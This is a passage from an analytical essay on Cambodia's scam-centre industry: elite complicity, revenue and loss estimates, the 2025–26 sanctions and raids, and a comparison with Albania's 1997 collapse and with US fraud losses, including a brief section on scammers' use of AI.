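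Sims (2025) makes the most detailed argument about Cambodia in *Policies and Patterns*, and concludes that party elites protect the industry and take part in it, and that its profits help pay for the security forces' loyalty. All 51 people and groups interviewed for the study named corruption as a cause, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because Sims chose them for their knowledge of the subject and interviewed no Cambodian officials. A Cambodian researcher was going to interview officials, but the authorities arrested him first, and observers widely linked the arrest to his reporting on the scam industry. Cambodia has long denied that senior officials are complicit, according to the German broadcaster DW.

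Even on Sims's account, the state was already corrupt before the scams began. The ruling party's networks had made money from illegal logging, land seizures and gambling since the 1990s, and scams were the newest and most profitable addition. Myanmar's government had likewise lost control of many border areas to armed groups long before scam centres opened there. In both countries, fraud gave the people who benefited from a weak or complicit state more money to keep it that way.

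### How large the industry is

Estimates of scam losses vary widely, partly because they measure different things. UNODC put losses in East and Southeast Asia at between $18 billion and $37 billion in 2023. Its estimate for 2025 was between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion (Koroleva, 2026, *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy*). The later figure also covers Australia and New Zealand, but reported Australian losses are only a little over $1 billion a year, so the wider area explains little of the increase, though better counting may explain more.

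Both figures measure what victims in the region lost to scammers anywhere, not what the scam centres earned. They leave out what the centres took from Americans and Europeans. In April 2025, UNODC estimated the industry's annual profits at just under $40 billion, according to a summary by BHRRC, a human rights organisation.

Sims estimates $12.5 billion to $19 billion a year for Cambodia alone, multiplying 100,000 or 150,000 workers by $350 a day each. Both inputs are uncertain, and the totals hold only if everyone works virtually every day of the year. Sims calls the estimates "undoubtedly rough". Sims prefers a range of $50 billion to $75 billion for all three countries, but the same formula with the study's own figure of 350,000 workers gives only about $45 billion.

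The common claim that scams equal up to 60% of Cambodia's economy compares the higher estimate of scam income with the country's 2022 output of about $32 billion. The Star's *Economists explain myth of Cambodia's scam income relationship to GDP* (2026) uses an output of $51 billion, which would make the range 25% to 37%. The economists it quotes add that official output excludes scam income, and that nobody knows how much of that income is spent in the country. Prime Minister Hun Manet has conceded that scam centres stimulated property and construction, according to Cambodia Investment Review, but denies that the money reached the state.

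The objections are fair, but buying political influence takes far less than 60% of an economy. One per cent of $12.5 billion is $125 million a year, enough to pay 10,000 officials $12,500 each, about four times the country's output per person.

The individual thefts may not be small either. Stealing $12.5 billion a year would take more than six million frauds at $2,000 each, but only about 105,000 at $118,500, the average investment-scam loss reported to the FBI. The true number is probably between the two, so some of the Mekong centres' total comes from large frauds.

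### Sanctions and raids

Foreign governments put much more pressure on the industry in 2025. In October the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on the Prince Group, one of Cambodia's largest conglomerates. American prosecutors moved to seize bitcoin then worth about $15 billion and linked to the group's founder, Chen Zhi. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, describes the seizure as a record. Chen had advised both Hun Manet and his father, the previous prime minister. The group denied wrongdoing. In January 2026 Cambodia handed Chen over to China.

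Between July 2025 and October 2026, Cambodian authorities acted against 972 scam sites, repatriated 23,760 foreigners, charged 5,032 suspects and froze more than $300 million in bank accounts, according to Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026). On Sims's estimates, $300 million equals six to nine days of the industry's revenue, though officials also froze hundreds of millions of dollars in other assets.

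It is less clear whom the campaign has reached. The government said the people arrested included 15 senior officials and law enforcement officers, according to AFP's *Cambodia Shuts Over 700 Cyberscam Locations* (2026). But in October The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026) found hardly any arrests of the powerful people the United States had linked to the industry. Residents near some sites saw workers leave before the police arrived, according to NYSEAN's *Raids across Phnom Penh and Surrounding Areas Disperse Scam Workers*. An analyst quoted in The Star's *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown* (2026) called most of the crackdowns "quite performative".

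A Cambodian official said in September that the country had eradicated its large compounds, but CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026) noted that the government had not published a full list of the sites it raided. The Vibes' *Amnesty report casts doubt on Cambodia's anti-scam drive* (2026) reported that Amnesty International had counted 86 compounds operating in April, a sharp increase. Some of that increase could come from large compounds splitting into smaller ones, some in residential areas, a 
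pattern an Interpol analyst described to the Miami Herald (2026).

In July, the *Annual Consultation Report Cambodia 2026* (2026) from AMRO, the region's economic monitor, noted that scam-related news had shaken some bank depositors' confidence. It expected the crackdown to weaken economic activity in the short term but still forecast growth of 4.2% for the year. If revenue worth a quarter of national output had been circulating inside Cambodia, and the raids had ended even half of it, the economy should have shrunk. Either most of the money never stayed in the country, or much of the industry has survived, or both.

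Some local effects are clear. Mahtani (2026), in *Cambodia cracked down on scams costing Americans billions*, describes luxury towers above the Mekong with entire floors deserted after police raids. During border fighting between Thailand and Cambodia, Thailand bombed several Cambodian casinos and hotels that it said were scam centres, according to CSIS's *From Fraud to the Frontlines*. Thai officials claimed that the Cambodian army was using the buildings, which is disputed.

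Cambodia's police and courts *failed* at a core function for years, because they did not stop a huge industry that held people captive in well-known buildings. Scams are only part of the reason for this failure, since the corruption is older than they are. The raids may improve that grade if they reach the owners. The government is stable, and the same party has ruled for more than four decades. Fraud has changed who benefits from the Cambodian state without making it collapse, and this change might be harder to reverse than Albania's months of chaos, because powerful people gain from it.

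### What AI adds to the scam centres

UNODC has documented scammers in the region using generative AI, deepfakes and automated fraud. One of its analysts called generative AI a "force multiplier" that lets less skilled groups run more sophisticated scams, according to JURIST's *UNODC report reveals Asian crime syndicates exploit advanced tech* (2024). DW lists AI with cryptocurrency and encrypted messaging among the technologies that have made scams cheaper and harder to detect. None of these sources estimates how much of the revenue depends on AI.

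AI has not yet replaced scam workers, since the industry still employs hundreds of thousands of people. If it does, a gang running chatbots on rented servers would not need a compound, guards or a cooperative police chief. It might then have less reason to buy influence over territory, although it would still need people to launder the money.

### Three conditions

Three conditions seem to matter when fraud changes a state: the sums are large relative to national output, many victims lose their money together, and the government is weak or implicated. Albania met all three. Cambodia met the first and third, but the victims were scattered abroad, and the fraud strengthened the government's allies instead of bringing it down.

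| | Albania, 1996–97 | Cambodia, 2025 | United States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money as a share of yearly output | 45–64% (total debt) | 25–60% (yearly revenue, very rough) | 0.2% (yearly losses) |
| Who loses it | Its own people | Mostly foreigners | Its own people |
| When victims find out | Nearly all within a few months | At different times | At different times |
| Government's position | Weak, with ties to the companies | Stable, with alleged ties to the gangs | No comparable ties |

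Two cases cannot prove a rule, and these two became well known because the fraud was so extreme. They cannot show how often fraud of similar size has left a state unharmed. They suggest that the total amount of fraud is a poor warning sign on its own. An official who wanted to know whether a country was following Albania's path would look for savings schemes whose customers could all demand their money at once, and for politicians who took money from the schemes' owners.

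### How far America is from Albania's ratio

Gallup's estimate of $68 billion in scam losses is about 0.2% of American output. AI would have to raise yearly losses about 200-fold, to nearly $14 trillion, to match Albania's lower ratio of 45%, and about 290-fold to match the higher ratio of 64%. Even from the Consumer Federation of America's much larger estimate, the increase would have to be more than 90-fold. If losses kept growing by 26% a year, as those reported to the FBI did in 2025, while output grew by 5%, losses would reach 45% of output in about 29 years.

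That comparison sets everything Albania's schemes owed at one moment against American losses in a single year. Five years of American losses at the 2025 rate would come to about 1.1% of a year's output, and AI would then have to raise them about 40-fold to match Albania's figure. But adding up the years overstates the danger, because the victims have already absorbed the earlier losses, whereas Albanians faced theirs all at once.

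A fairer comparison for the Albanian schemes' accumulated debts is another accumulated total. When Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, the largest pyramid-type scheme in American history, failed in December 2008, its customers' statements showed balances of about $65 billion. As in Albania, much of that was profit that had never existed. The balances equalled about 0.4% of that year's US output, roughly a hundredth of Albania's ratio, and the fraud's collapse did not threaten the government, even during a banking crisis.

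American losses could do much more harm in the countries where the money goes than in the United States. The $68 billion is more than Cambodia produces in a year. If AI raised American losses by a quarter, or $17 billion, and all the extra money went to gangs in Cambodia, the gangs would gain a sum equal to a third of the Cambodian economy. Losses in the United States would rise from about 0.22% of output to 0.27%, which few Americans would notice.
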